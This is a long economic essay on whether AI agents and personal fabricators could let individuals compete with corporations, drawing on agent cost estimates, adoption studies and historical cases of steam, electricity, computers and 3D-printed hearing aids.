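The best public figure for what an agent costs comes from Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw and now works at OpenAI. For 30 days he ran about 100 coding agents at once, mostly on GPT-5.5. The bill was $1.3 million at list prices, which OpenAI paid. He used a faster, more expensive setting, and at normal speed the same work would have cost about $300,000, or $3,000 per agent for the 30 days.

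An individual who wanted 30,000 agents at that price would pay $90 million a month, or about $1.1 billion a year. This assumes that:

- Each of Anthropic's agents does as much work as one of Steinberger's.
- The number of agents stays at 30,000 day and night.
- The individual uses a model that costs the same as GPT-5.5 did.
- The individual pays list prices, without a bulk discount.
- Checking the agents' work costs nothing.

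It is possible to check the first assumption. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic's monitors analysed more than a billion agent decisions in August. That is about 33,000 for each of the 30,000 agents, while each of Steinberger's made 76,000 requests. If a decision is roughly the same thing as a request, Anthropic's agents were less than half as busy, and the cost falls too:

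| Monthly cost at list prices | Normal speed | Fast setting |
|---|---|---|
| One of Steinberger's agents | $3,000 | $13,000 |
| 30,000 agents as busy as his | $90 million | $390 million |
| One billion requests | $40 million | $170 million |

A request may contain several decisions, in which case even $40 million is too high. Anthropic's own cost is probably lower, since it doesn't pay itself a profit.

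The median American household earned about $84,000 in 2024. A tenth of that, $700 a month, would run one AI agent for a week each month. Anthropic's 30,000 agents would amount to nearly 130,000 times as much AI. Even if those agents cost only $40 million a month, Anthropic would still be spending about 57,000 times as much as the household.

Individual researchers at AI companies also use far more AI than a household can afford. By mid-August, OpenAI's median researcher was using more than $600 worth a day at list prices. Those in the top tenth were using more than $7,000 a day, about what the median household earns in a month.

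Running a model at home is cheaper. An RTX 5090 draws up to 575 watts, so running it nonstop costs about $70 a month at the 17 cents a kilowatt-hour used earlier. If it could do the work of one $3,000 agent, it would pay for itself in about six weeks. But each of Steinberger's agents handled about 200 million tokens a day (a token is a short piece of text), which is probably more than one card can process with a capable model. Buying 30,000 cards would cost $114 million, and they would draw 17 megawatts. A home computer therefore solves the problem of access, but it can perhaps do only the work of one modest engineer.

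Falling AI prices will help individuals. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen by a factor of five to ten each year. If that continued, the $90 million load would cost $700 a month in five to seven years. A household would then have as much AI engineering as Anthropic used in August 2026, which would be plenty to design almost anything it wanted.

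But lower prices help the company too. If an individual and a company each spend as much as before, both can run more agents, but the ratio between them doesn't change. Companies are also spending more. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the value of the coding agents OpenAI's researchers use has recently doubled roughly every month. That can't last, since a year of monthly doublings would multiply it by about 4,000, but few household budgets are growing at all. *The Price of Progress* notes that much of the recent progress on advanced benchmarks came from more expensive models, so the best model at any given time may not get cheaper.

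Even a person who had 30,000 agents would have trouble using them. OpenAI found that, of the tasks its agents completed successfully that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half had needed a human to step in at least once. Suppose each agent completes four such tasks a day and half of them need ten minutes of somebody's attention. Then 30,000 agents need 10,000 hours of attention a day, or full-time work for 1,250 people. Human review of code has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*.

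This currently helps people who work in organisations, but it would stop mattering if agents became reliable enough to check one another. Money would then be the main limit. Anthropic has described a possible future in which a company of 100 people does the work of 10,000 or 100,000. One person might then do the work of 100 or 1,000. That would make an individual as productive as many of today's companies, but the 100-person company would still produce 100 times as much.

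### What people already invent at home

People without laboratories invent a lot. *Comparing Business and Household Sector Innovation in Consumer Products* (von Hippel, de Jong and Flowers, 2012) surveyed 1,173 British adults and found that 6.1 per cent had created or modified a consumer product in the previous three years, which suggests 2.9 million people nationwide. One respondent had painted the two halves of a clock face different colours to help a child tell the time. Including the value of their time, household inventors spent more than 1.4 times as much each year as all British companies did on research and development for consumer products.

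Britain may be unusual. Von Hippel, Ogawa and de Jong (2011), in *The Age of the Consumer-Innovator*, found that household inventors spent about a third as much as companies in the United States and about an eighth as much in Japan. The comparison also covers only consumer products, so it leaves out jet engines, medicines and chipmaking machines.

British household inventors each spent about $1,800 a year in time and money, or $5.2 billion in total. At that rate, each inventor could pay for one AI agent for 18 days a year, and all of them together could pay for more than 140,000 agents running all year, nearly five times the number on Anthropic's platform. This isn't a forecast, because much of the $5.2 billion was the value of people's spare time, which they can't spend on computing. But it shows that individuals as a group could plausibly match a leading company's supply of AI, even though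 each would have only a tiny share.

Individuals would have to pool their efforts for this to work, and most household inventors don't. Only about one in six of the British inventions spread to anyone else, though hardly any of the inventors had legally protected them. If a million households each ask their own AI to improve the same clock, they will pay for the same work a million times, whereas a company would pay once and sell the result to all of them. Households could avoid this waste without a company by sharing designs, as people already do with free software.

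### Who writes free software, and who pays them

*The Value of Open Source Software* (Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou, 2024) estimates that rewriting the free software that companies use most would cost about $4.15 billion if it were all written once. If every company had to write its own version of each program it used, the total would be $8.8 trillion, roughly 2,100 times as much.

The larger figure overstates what companies would lose if free software disappeared, because many would buy the same program from one supplier instead of each writing their own. But the calculation shows how much people can gain by sharing a design once somebody has paid its fixed cost. A free library of designs for home fabricators could be similarly valuable and would weaken the advantage that fixed costs give to large sellers.

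Hoffmann and colleagues found that 5 per cent of the developers produced 96 per cent of the value of this work. So even where the tools are cheap and anyone may contribute, most users depend on a few experts. AI might widen that group by letting people write programs they couldn't write before. But when Anthropic studied how people use coding agents, it found that the agents were not replacing expertise, and that people who understood more about their field got more good work out of them.

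Many of the experts also work for corporations, even those who develop Linux. The *2017 Linux Kernel Development Report* (Corbet and Kroah-Hartman, 2017) found that developers known to be unpaid had written about 8 per cent of the recent changes to Linux's core. Intel employees had written 13 per cent, and employees of Red Hat, which sells support for Linux, had written 7 per cent.

This makes Linux better evidence that corporations will pay for free designs when it suits them than that volunteers can beat corporations. Intel sells more chips if Linux runs well on them. Similarly, a company that sold feedstock for home fabricators might pay engineers to publish good furniture designs that used a lot of it. Households would get the furniture for the price of the materials, which would be very good for self-provision. But the company would decide which designs to pay for, and would have no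 reason to publish any that gave it an advantage over its customers or rivals.

Physical designs have also been harder to share than software. A volunteer can test a change to a program in seconds at almost no cost, but testing a change to a pump means making a new part and waiting to see whether it wears out. A home fabricator would remove most of the cost of making the part. It wouldn't shorten a test that takes a thousand hours of pumping, though a thousand volunteers could each test a different version at the same time.

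### Whether AI is helping small producers catch up

The evidence is mixed on whether individuals and small firms adopt AI quickly, start more companies alone and gain more from it than large firms do. One might expect all three if AI mainly helped them.

The US Census Bureau regularly asks businesses whether they use AI. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2024) found in *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time* that the share using it rose from 3.7 per cent in September 2023 to 5.4 per cent in February 2024. Large firms used AI more than small ones, though use did not rise steadily with size, and young firms used it more than older ones. In the summer of 2025, use among firms with more than 250 employees fell from about 14 to about 12 per cent, while the figure for all firms stayed between 9 and 10 per cent. The bureau then broadened its question, which raised the reported share sharply, so later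 figures are hard to compare with these.

So small firms are not much less likely than large ones to use AI at all. But a survey like this counts a plumber who asks a chatbot to write an invoice the same as a company running 30,000 agents. It therefore measures access to AI better than how much AI each firm uses, and individuals are much closer to corporations in access than in amount used.

Data on founders show a similar pattern. According to the *Solo Founders Report* (2025) by Carta, which manages ownership records for start-ups, the share of new companies with only one founder rose from about 24 per cent in 2019 to 36 per cent in the first half of 2025. AI may have helped, but ChatGPT appeared only in late 2022, so it can't explain the earlier part of the rise. Solo founders started 35 per cent of the new companies in Carta's data for 2024 but only 17 per cent of those that raised venture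 capital that year. Either they needed less money, which would support the levelling view, or investors still preferred teams.

Experiments give better evidence of AI's effects. *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2025) reports an experiment in which 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble developed ideas for new products, alone or in pairs and with or without AI. People working alone with AI produced ideas about as good as those from pairs without it, so AI did replace a colleague. But pairs with AI were the most likely to produce the very best ideas. That fits the coordination view's counterargument that organisations would have AI too.

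Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) gave some small-business owners in Kenya an AI adviser through WhatsApp and compared them with owners who didn't get one. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* reports no effect on average. Businesses that had been doing well before the trial improved by about 15 per cent, while those that had been doing badly did about 8 per cent worse. The owners of the weaker businesses had asked for help with harder problems.

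These results conflict with an earlier experiment by Noy and Zhang (2023), *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, in which professionals did short writing tasks. ChatGPT cut the time they took by about 40 per cent, and the weakest writers gained the most. The most likely explanation is that the researchers chose the writing tasks, whereas a business owner has to decide which problem to work on and which advice to ignore. Inventing a product is more like running a business in this respect. If so, AI will help individuals who already have good judgement compete with companies, but may do little for everyone else until it can supply judgement too.

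Even that might not take very long, but all three experiments tested models from 2023 or 2024, and none tested an individual with a few agents against a company with thousands.

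## What steam and electricity did to small producers

Steam and electricity are two of the best-documented cases of small producers competing with large ones as a new general-purpose technology spread. A small steam engine was much worse value than a large one, whereas a small electric motor works nearly as well as a large one. If good small machines are enough to keep small producers competitive, electricity should have helped them far more than steam did.

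### Why steam favoured large workshops

Part of the reason is that larger steam engines waste a smaller share of their heat. An engine loses heat through its surfaces, and a cylinder with twice the dimensions holds eight times as much steam but has only four times the surface. Engines also need workers to feed the boiler and maintain the machinery. If two workers together cost $1,000 a year, they add $100 a year to the cost of each horsepower from a ten-horsepower engine, but only $10 from a hundred-horsepower engine. The real saving is smaller because a larger engine burns more coal and may need more workers, but it rarely needs ten times as many.

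Large establishments could also afford several boilers, as Atack, Bateman and Margo (2007) point out in *Steam power, establishment size, and labor productivity growth*. They could then clean or repair one while the others kept the machines running. In 1880, 41 per cent of steam-powered factories had more than one boiler, compared with 11 per cent of smaller steam-powered establishments. (A factory here means an establishment with at least 16 workers.)

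These figures come from samples of American census returns, which also record how steam spread:

| | 1850 | 1880 |
|---|---|---|
| Establishments that used steam | 7% | 21% |
| Manufacturing workers in establishments that used steam | 18% | 51% |
| Factory workers in establishments that used steam | 23% | 63% |
| Other manufacturing workers in establishments that used steam | 10% | 26% |
| Manufacturing workers in factories | 62% | 77% |

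By 1880 about a fifth of establishments used steam, but they employed half the workers. Atack and colleagues calculate that the move to steam could explain slightly more than half of the growth in factory employment. They think this estimate is probably too high, because they couldn't allow for everything else that was changing.

They also compared value added per worker (the value of output minus raw materials) in about 20,000 establishments, allowing for differences in size, industry and location. Small establishments with steam added about 27 per cent more value per worker than similar ones without an engine or waterwheel. For factories, the advantage was about 53 per cent.

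Much of this advantage arose because establishments with engines had more equipment of every kind. After allowing for that too, the advantage falls to about 20 per cent in factories and 4 per cent in small establishments, and the 4 per cent could easily be chance. So a small workshop gained little more from an engine than from any other extra equipment, while a factory gained a good deal more.

Some of the 20 per cent may be due to better managers having bought the steam engines, rather than to the engines themselves. The surviving returns for 1880 also leave out most textile and iron plants, which Atack and colleagues tried to correct by giving more weight to the few that remain.

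Power was only part of the factories' advantage, though. Atack, Margo and Rhode (2022), in *Mechanization Takes Command?*, digitised the data in a government report of 1899. In one example they take from it, two men in an artisan's shop did 118 hours of work to make a plough. A factory divided the job into 97 tasks among 52 workers and needed 3.75 hours of work per plough, about a thirtieth as much. The paper found that producers had mechanised about half of their operations and that engine power accounted for only about a quarter to a third of the overall gain in productivity.

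Suppose the plough factory's thirtyfold gain was the product of three equal improvements, each a little over threefold, and power was one of them. An artisan with all the power he wanted would then have needed about 37 hours to make a plough, still ten times as long as the factory. Dividing the work among specialists probably accounts for part of the remaining difference, which fits the coordination view.

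### Kropotkin's prediction about electricity

A modern one-horsepower electric motor turns about 85 per cent of its electricity into motion, and a hundred-horsepower motor about 95 per cent. Neither needs a boiler or someone to stoke one. The advantages of size moved to the power station, which could sell electricity to both a cabinetmaker and a steelworks.

The electric motor is the closest precedent for personal fabrication. Like the motor, a home fabricator would be a small machine for people who could never afford the large one, and its owners would still have to buy from a large supplier, in this case for feedstock and power.

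The Russian geographer and anarchist Peter Kropotkin claimed in *Fields, Factories and Workshops* (1912) that electricity was giving small industries a new start. He had first written about new ways of transmitting power in essays from 1888 to 1890. By 1912, he said, villages were getting electricity from water power, and in some cities the generators that lit the streets at night powered workshops by day.

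But he thought small workshops failed mainly because they were bad at buying materials and selling their goods, not because power was expensive. In the chapter *Small Industries and Industrial Villages (continued)*, he pointed out that workshops in Sheffield and Paris could already rent power from a central engine in their building. If Sheffield's cutlers all joined one big factory, it might not make knives any more cheaply, but it would pay less for iron and coal and find buyers more easily.

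Kropotkin's remedy was cooperation. Cooperative workshops had almost always failed fifty years earlier, but he thought they were now succeeding because a network of cooperative shops sold what they made. He admired Switzerland, where some cantons supplied cheap power to people's homes and supported cooperatives and technical schools.

He also accepted that some small trades would disappear. Hand looms couldn't compete in plain cloth, which mills wove by the million yards, and he expected the same in much of hardware and pottery. He thought small workshops would do better in trades that needed taste or constant new designs, such as toys, instruments and bicycles. He had some evidence that small workshops were still common. In Belgium in 1896, about a sixth of industrial workers, not counting miners and people who worked alone or with their families, were in workshops that averaged fewer than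 three employees.

Kropotkin's argument is stronger than the claim that anyone with a motor can match a factory. It also suggests why people can provide for themselves more easily than they can match a corporation's power. A family that prints chairs for its own use doesn't need to find customers. If it tries to live by selling chairs, it has to find them, as the Sheffield cutlers did.

### From one shaft to many motors

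In "From Shafts to Wires", an article from 1983, the historian Warren Devine described how factories changed over to electricity. The change had roughly four stages:

1. A steam engine or waterwheel turns a long shaft under the ceiling, and belts carry the motion from the shaft to every machine.
2. One large electric motor replaces the engine and turns the same shaft.
3. Several smaller motors each turn a short shaft for one group of machines.
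4. Every machine has its own motor.

Going from the first stage to the second changed little inside the factory. The whole shaft still turned even if only one machine was working, and friction wasted a lot of the power. Owners had crowded their machines around the shafts, often on several floors, and couldn't simply arrange them in the order the work was done.

Once each machine had its own motor, owners could arrange the machines to suit the work. They could build on one floor, put cranes where the belts had been, and stop one machine without stopping the others. Devine thought these changes mattered more than the energy saved.

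The economist Paul David's 1990 article "The Dynamo and the Computer" explains why American factories didn't see most of the productivity gains from electricity until the 1920s, although Thomas Edison had opened his first power stations in 1882. Most of the benefit required a new kind of factory, which engineers and architects had to learn to design, and owners had little reason to tear down old factories that still worked. According to *Gains from Factory Electrification* (Damron, 2025), electricity's share of the power in American manufacturing rose from 10 per cent in 1900 to 80 per cent in 1930.

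Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues think the main obstacle was a lack of cheap electricity (*Powering Up Productivity*, 2020). Early power lines couldn't carry electricity cheaply over long distances, so factories near a hydroelectric plant had a large advantage. Even in 1947, manufacturers more than 70 km from an early plant paid about one cent more per kilowatt-hour, a difference equal to roughly half the average price.

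The study found that the productivity gap between industries that had used a lot of power in 1890 and those that had used little grew faster in counties within 70 km of a power plant. Being near a plant gave the high-power industries an extra productivity gain of about 4 per cent by 1900 and 11 per cent by 1920. The comparison removes the effects of anything that affected a whole county or industry equally, such as a good harbour or a new kind of loom.

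When they ignored location and compared only industries, they found no clear benefit until 1930. That would explain why earlier researchers, who mostly looked at whole industries, thought the gains came so slowly.

The two explanations are more compatible than they look. Where power was cheap, some factories did reorganise early. A textile mill in Columbia, South Carolina, ran on electric motors from 1894 because the river bank was too steep for the mill to use the water directly. But even near the hydroelectric plants, the benefit nearly tripled between 1900 and 1920, so factories still seem to have needed time to make full use of electricity.

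Unlike those factory owners, a household would have no old plant to write off, but it would still depend on cheap energy. If a nanofactory used as much electricity as Phoenix estimated, people with cheap power would again benefit first.

### What happened to plant size and small firms

If Kropotkin was right, electricity should have led to more small workshops, but they are hard to find in the American figures. The average factory had about 23 wage earners in 1899 and about 42 in 1929, according to the US census of manufactures. Some of that increase is artificial, because from 1921 officials left out establishments that made less than $5,000 worth of goods a year. They had also stopped counting hand trades and neighbourhood workshops after 1899, so the census missed many of the businesses Kropotkin cared about most.

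Fiszbein and colleagues tested this more directly, though only to check their method. Power-intensive industries near hydroelectric plants did not end up with noticeably more establishments in any census year. Their data cover large urban counties, so electricity could still have done more for village workshops.

Electricity also changed who worked in factories. In the industries and places where it had the most effect, the share of skilled craftsmen fell, the share of low-skilled production workers rose, and the number of different occupations increased. This was closer to the opposite of what Kropotkin had hoped for, which was skilled people doing varied work in small shops.

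The result most favourable to small producers is that electricity increased both output and employment where firms had been small to begin with. Where firms had been large, it raised productivity without adding jobs. Fiszbein and colleagues suggest that large firms kept more of the savings.

Suppose electricity cuts the cost of making a chair from $10 to $9. In a town with fifty chairmakers, competition forces the price down, people buy more chairs and the makers hire more workers. If one big company makes all the town's chairs, it can leave the price alone and keep the extra dollar.

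So small firms could use electric motors well. But if firms in those industries took on more workers and the number of firms didn't rise, the typical firm must have grown. The successful ones probably didn't stay small. The example also matters for households that don't make anything, because cheap production lowers prices only if producers compete.

### How technologies spread between countries

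Economists have better data on how technologies spread between countries than on how they spread from companies to individuals. In "An Exploration of Technology Diffusion" (2010), Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn studied 15 technologies in 166 countries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, with shorter delays for newer technologies.

Comin and Martí Mestieri later distinguished between how soon a technology arrives in a country and how intensively people there use it. For example, two countries might both get telephones in 1900, but one installs a line in every house and the other only a few in government offices. Over two centuries, poor countries came closer to rich ones in how soon they got new technologies but fell further behind in how much they used them. Comin and Mestieri think these two trends explain much of the growth in the income gap between them.

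The same pattern appears with AI. The gap between households and companies is much smaller in access to good models than in how much they can use them. With home fabricators, individuals might get their first machine soon after companies do but still own only one each, while a company owns a million.

A person differs from a country in several ways that make this comparison unreliable:

- Even a poor country has doctors, engineers, banks and courts, so it already divides up its labour. One person with a fabricator can't do that alone.
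- A country that adopts a technology late grows more slowly but usually survives. A small firm that adopts late may go bankrupt, or a larger firm may buy it.
- None of the technologies in these studies could copy itself. Poor countries used fewer telephones partly because they couldn't afford more, whereas the owner of an unlocked nanofactory could simply make more.

Self-copying could let individuals catch up in intensity of use much faster than poor countries have, at least until feedstock or energy ran short.

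In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that a country's economic power depends most on how widely it spreads general-purpose technologies, and less on inventing them or leading the most exciting new industry. This sounds encouraging for levellers. Germany had the best chemical industry in the late nineteenth century, but the United States pulled ahead by using machine tools and interchangeable parts across many industries. It had trained large numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers who could apply new methods.

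By this reasoning, a country where every household had a fabricator and knew how to use it might do better than one where a single company had the most advanced version. But Ding is explaining differences between countries, not between people within a country. A technology can spread widely through large companies without making individuals more powerful. Giant corporations were also growing in the United States, his best example of successful diffusion.

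### A century of corporate concentration

Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann (2024), in *100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration*, measured that growth with American tax records from 1918 to 2018. The published records group corporations by size and give the number in each group and their total assets or earnings for each year. Because the records don't list individual companies, the economists fitted curves to the grouped data to estimate how much belonged to the largest 1 per cent of corporations. Simpler methods gave nearly the same results.

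The largest 1 per cent of corporations owned 70 per cent of all corporate assets in 1931 and 97 per cent in 2018. The share owned by the largest 0.1 per cent rose even more, from 47 to 88 per cent. Sales figures start later, and the top 1 per cent's share of sales rose less, from 60 per cent in 1959 to 80 per cent in 2018.

The timing differed between industries:

| Share of assets owned by the largest 1% of corporations | 1930s | 1970s | 2010s |
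|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | 67% | 85% | 95% |
| Mining | 54% | 78% | 93% |
| Retail and wholesale trade | 49% | 54% | 86% |
| Services | 46% | 57% | 87% |
| Construction | 42% | 43% | 63% |
| Agriculture | 33% | 31% | 47% |

Manufacturing and mining became more concentrated mainly before the 1970s, and trade and services mainly afterwards, as companies were buying computers. The largest corporations gained mostly at the expense of medium-sized ones, because the smallest half had owned too little to lose much.

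The 100 largest manufacturers' share of manufacturing assets rose from about 20 per cent in 1909 to more than half by the 1970s, even as small motors became cheap and common. This is strong evidence that good small machines don't by themselves stop large companies from pulling ahead. It doesn't prove that motors helped large companies, because mergers, national advertising and better transport could all have done so.

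One possible explanation is the fixed cost of new products. In the 2021 draft of *100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration*, the same economists found that an industry's concentration rose most when it was investing heavily in research and information technology, as Hanson's argument about design costs would predict. The published article leaves this analysis out of its main text, and the correlation can't show whether the investment caused the concentration or the reverse.

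One weakness of measuring the top 1 per cent is that its share can rise just because more small companies are founded. The number of American corporations rose from 463,000 in 1930 to 5.8 million in 2010, so the top 1 per cent grew from about 4,600 companies to about 58,000. In a hypothetical country with 100 corporations, the largest owns 40 per cent of the assets and the next nine own another 40 per cent between them. If 900 people then set up one-person companies with almost no assets, the top 1 per cent becomes ten companies instead of one, and its share rises from 40 to 80 per cent although no company has grown.

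This would particularly mislead anyone studying whether individuals can match corporations, since more people starting companies alone would look like rising concentration. To check for the problem, Kwon and colleagues measured the top 1 per cent as a share of the top 10 per cent, and also followed a fixed number of businesses, such as the 500 largest manufacturers. Both measures rose similarly, so the long-term trend seems real even if the exact percentages depend on the method.

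A company with a large share of national assets can also face strong competition. If a national chain opens a shop in a town that had only one, local customers have more choice even though national concentration rises. The data cover production within the United States, so they largely miss competition from imports. Kwon and colleagues don't claim to measure market power.

Large companies' share of employment has grown much less. The top 1 per cent of firms, ranked by number of workers, employed 55 per cent of workers in 1979 and about 60 per cent in the 2010s. Many people still work for smaller firms, though those firms own very little of the country's productive capital.

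None of these measures includes what people make or do for themselves. The historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan has described how American families who had sent their washing to commercial laundries began doing it at home again when they got electric washing machines. Small motors let these families do their own washing, but they bought the machines from large manufacturers.

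## What computers and 3D printing did to small producers

Computers are in some ways a better precedent for a home fabricator than electric motors, because one cheap computer can do many different jobs. They also began as machines that only large organisations could afford.

### From shared mainframes to rented computers

In the 1960s and 1970s, most people who used a computer shared a mainframe, a room-sized machine usually made by IBM and owned by a company, a university or a government. Many people could work at separate terminals while the machine switched rapidly between their tasks.

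According to a rule of thumb called Grosch's law, a computer's power rose with the square of its price. A machine that cost 100 times as much would be 10,000 times as powerful, so each calculation would cost a hundredth as much. By this rule, small computers were poor value, like small steam engines, so it made sense to share a large one.

Robin Hanson recalled on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that many people expected everyone to keep sharing a few huge computers. Instead, people eagerly bought personal computers, even though computing cost more on them, because sharing a machine involved a lot of administration. Mass-produced processors later made small computers cheap as well as convenient.

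A shopkeeper with an Apple II and VisiCalc, the spreadsheet program released in 1979, could try twenty versions of a budget in an afternoon. For office work like this, individuals came close to matching corporations.

IBM lost much of its power over the market, but individuals didn't gain it. When IBM launched its personal computer in 1981, it bought the processor from Intel and the operating system from Microsoft. Other manufacturers soon copied the rest of the design and competed fiercely on price. Nearly all of them still needed Microsoft's software, and most used Intel's chips. In 1999 a US judge found that Microsoft had at least 95 per cent of the market for operating systems on these computers.

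Shared computers came back in 2006, when Amazon began renting out computers over the internet for ten cents an hour. At that price, a thousand computers for an hour cost $100, the same as one computer for six weeks. A person with a big calculation to run could briefly have as much computing as a large company, without buying the machines. Renting the thousand computers for a year, however, would have cost $876,000.

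Rented computers helped some very small companies compete with large ones. Instagram, which ran on Amazon's computers, had 13 employees and about 30 million users in 2012, when Facebook agreed to buy it for $1 billion. Instagram is one of the best examples of a few people threatening a corporation, although the sale made them Facebook employees. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together now have more than 60 per cent of the market for rented computing.

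Once the internet made sharing computers easy, many people and companies went back to it. This also weakens an argument for home fabricators based on Hanson's example, which suggests that people might pay extra to own a machine if sharing one is a nuisance. If an AI agent could order anything from a nearby factory and have it delivered within hours, fewer households would own a fabricator.

### Whether computers made firms smaller

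Economists have found evidence that information technology makes firms smaller and evidence that it helps the largest ones grow.

Brynjolfsson, Malone and colleagues (1994), in *Does Information Technology Lead to Smaller Firms?*, tried to explain why economic activity in the United States had been shifting to smaller firms since about 1975. They compared industries' investment in information technology with four measures of firm size, including employees and sales per firm. Industries that invested more tended to have smaller firms afterwards. In the 1991 draft, they reported that the effect was strongest after two to three years.

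The delay makes it less likely that small firms caused the investment, but it doesn't rule out a common cause, such as foreign competition that drove firms both to computerise and to shed workers. Still, the result is what Coase's theory predicts if computers cut the cost of using markets more than the cost of managing.

Less encouragingly for small producers, Bessen (2020) found in *Industry Concentration and Information Technology* that proprietary systems, which firms build for their own use and don't sell, explained most of the growth in industry concentration. The top four firms in each industry benefited disproportionately. His 2017 draft also linked these systems to larger plants, higher output per worker and higher profit margins for the top four firms compared with the rest.

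Large firms might buy more software simply because they are large. To deal with this, Bessen used instrumental variables, a method that relies on a factor that affects concentration only through an industry's use of technology. If industries that use more technology because of that factor also become more concentrated, the technology is probably the cause. The method fails if the factor affects concentration in some other way, so "most of the growth" is less certain than it sounds. Kwon and colleagues' tax records show concentration rising for decades before firms had any software, so software can't be the only cause.

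Companies' yearly investment in internal software has grown from $19 billion in 1985 to more than $240 billion, according to Bessen's figures in Becker's Hospital Review's *Innovation faces huge obstacles from big tech*. If those figures are not adjusted for inflation, the real increase is still about fivefold, and large firms account for most of it. Leading firms have also become harder to displace. EnterpriseAM quotes Bessen's estimate that the chance of a top-four firm losing its place within four years has fallen from over 20 per cent to around 10 per cent.

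Economists writing for ProMarket say that information technology helped Walmart improve its supply chain and become a leading retailer. A corner shop can buy the same laptop as Walmart but not its logistics software, which would be of little use anyway without thousands of shops to supply.

The two findings are compatible partly because one measures average firm size and the other measures the largest firms' share of sales. Suppose an industry has 100 firms with 10,000 workers, and the four largest employ 4,000 people and make 40 per cent of sales. Computers then make it easier to start small specialist firms. Ten years later there are 200 firms with the same 10,000 workers, so the average firm has shrunk from 100 workers to 50. The four largest still employ 4,000 people, but their private software has raised their share of sales to 60 per cent.

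Who can use the technology probably matters too. A spreadsheet that anyone can buy mostly helps people who couldn't afford a mainframe, but private software, which only its owner can use, mostly helps that owner. The earlier study covered a period when cheap computers were new, and much of the growth in private software came later.

### Hearing aids and the prediction that trade would shrink

In-ear hearing aids are the most direct test of what happens when 3D printing takes over an industry. Each one needs a plastic shell shaped to the wearer's ear, which technicians used to make largely by hand. 3D printing cut the process from nine steps to three: scanning, modelling and printing.

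People who expected 3D printing to move production closer to customers also expected it to reduce trade. One forecast was that it could eliminate as much as 40 per cent of world trade by 2040. *Is 3D Printing a Threat to Global Trade?* (Freund, Mulabdic and Ruta, 2019) tests this idea on hearing aids, taking 2007 as the year the industry switched to printing. Phonak, the largest producer, switched in fewer than 500 days. Its rival GN ReSound began exploring printing in 2002 and used it for 90 per cent of production by 2008.

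Freund and colleagues compared the growth of hearing-aid exports after 2007 with that of similar goods, such as other medical and optical instruments. Their data covered 117 countries from 1995 to 2016. If hearing-aid exports would have grown at the same rate as the others without 3D printing, any extra growth must be due to printing.

| What they compared hearing-aid exports with | Estimated increase due to printing |
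|---|---|
| Other high-tech instruments (2019, preferred estimate) | 58% |
| A wider group of instruments and high-tech goods (2019) | 78% |
| A mix of exports that had matched each country's hearing-aid exports before the switch (2019) | 56% by 2016 |

The last estimate covers only 33 countries, and chance alone would produce an effect that large about one time in eight. All three estimates also assume that nothing else boosted hearing aid exports after 2007. Freund, Mulabdic and Ruta (2022) dealt with this problem better in the published version by using differences in when producers switched to 3D printing. They estimated that exports rose by roughly 80 per cent and found no sign that production had moved closer to customers.

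3D printing seems to have made hearing aids cheaper and better, so people bought more of them. The average price of hearing aids imported into the United States fell by about a quarter after 2007. Among Americans over 70 with hearing loss, the share using hearing aids rose from 26 per cent in 2008 to 32 per cent in 2013.

Some of the growth may have had little to do with printing. Freund and colleagues say that nearly all hearing aids are 3D printed, but according to Additive Manufacturing Research, a market-research firm, most customers now get hearing aids that aren't custom-made. Manufacturers increasingly print parts of these too, but they don't need to scan the customer's ear to make a standard case.

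### Why nobody prints hearing aids at home

A printer for hearing aids costs about $150,000, which a large clinic could probably afford. But the clinic would also need scanners, modelling software and technicians who can fit the electronics into a tiny shell. High-volume production spreads these costs over many hearing aids. Hearing aids are light and cheap to ship, so a clinic would save almost nothing by making its own, and it would still have to buy the microphones and chips.

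Levellers often point out that sending a design to a household costs almost nothing, but so does sending a scan of a patient's ear to a factory. Christian Sandström, a researcher who studied the hearing-aid industry's switch to 3D printing, wrote on his blog, disruptiveinnovation.se, that printing had set off a wave of offshoring instead of bringing manufacturing back to Western countries. GN's hearing business, for example, has plants in Denmark, China and Malaysia and recently opened one in the United States, according to Fierce Biotech's *Amplifon to build vertical hearing aid player with €2.3B GN acquisition*. Starkey, an American maker, prints 98 per cent of its hearing aids in its facilities around the world, according to the US International Trade Commission.

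Freund and colleagues also looked at 35 other products that manufacturers were beginning to print, such as running shoes and artificial limbs, and found that trade in these grew faster than trade in similar goods. But the effect was weaker for heavier products and might even reverse for bulky ones. Cheap printing might therefore move production of sofas closer to buyers, while phones would still come from far away. UC San Diego's *Despite Fears, 3D Printing Has Positive Effects on Global Trade* adds that production could still become more local if printers became more accessible to small producers or consumers. An OECD paper described in Fields's *OECD dismisses 3D printing trade threat* concluded that it was too early to say that printing would replace trade.

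### What happened to the hearing-aid makers

3D printing did not bring many small producers into the hearing-aid industry. Hearing Review (2018) describes a burst of takeovers between 1999 and 2001 that left six large companies dominating the industry. The industry switched to printing after that, and the six still had about 99 per cent of the world market more than a decade later. One of them might have disappeared sooner if a German ruling in 2007 had not blocked GN's sale to Phonak's owner, according to Hearing Review's *Staff Standpoint* (2018).

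The six hearing aid makers became five after Widex and Sivantos agreed to merge in 2018. An analyst quoted in Jacobsen and Schuetze's *Sivantos owner EQT forges $8 billion hearing aid deal* expected three companies to have about 25 per cent of the market each, GN 16 per cent and Starkey 9 per cent. By 2026 the five had an estimated 90 per cent of the world market, according to The Capitol Forum's *Four Years After OTC Hearing Aid Rule, Competition in Hearing Aid Market* (2026). The apparent fall from 99 per cent may only reflect different ways of counting.

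*The non-disruptive emergence of an Ecosystem for 3D Printing* (Sandström, 2016) found that 3D printing had little effect on competition between hearing aid makers. Firms that switched early had more trouble choosing a printer, and Sandström suggests on his blog that latecomers may even have had lower costs. A newcomer could buy a printer too, but it would still need good electronics, patents and audiologists willing to sell its products.

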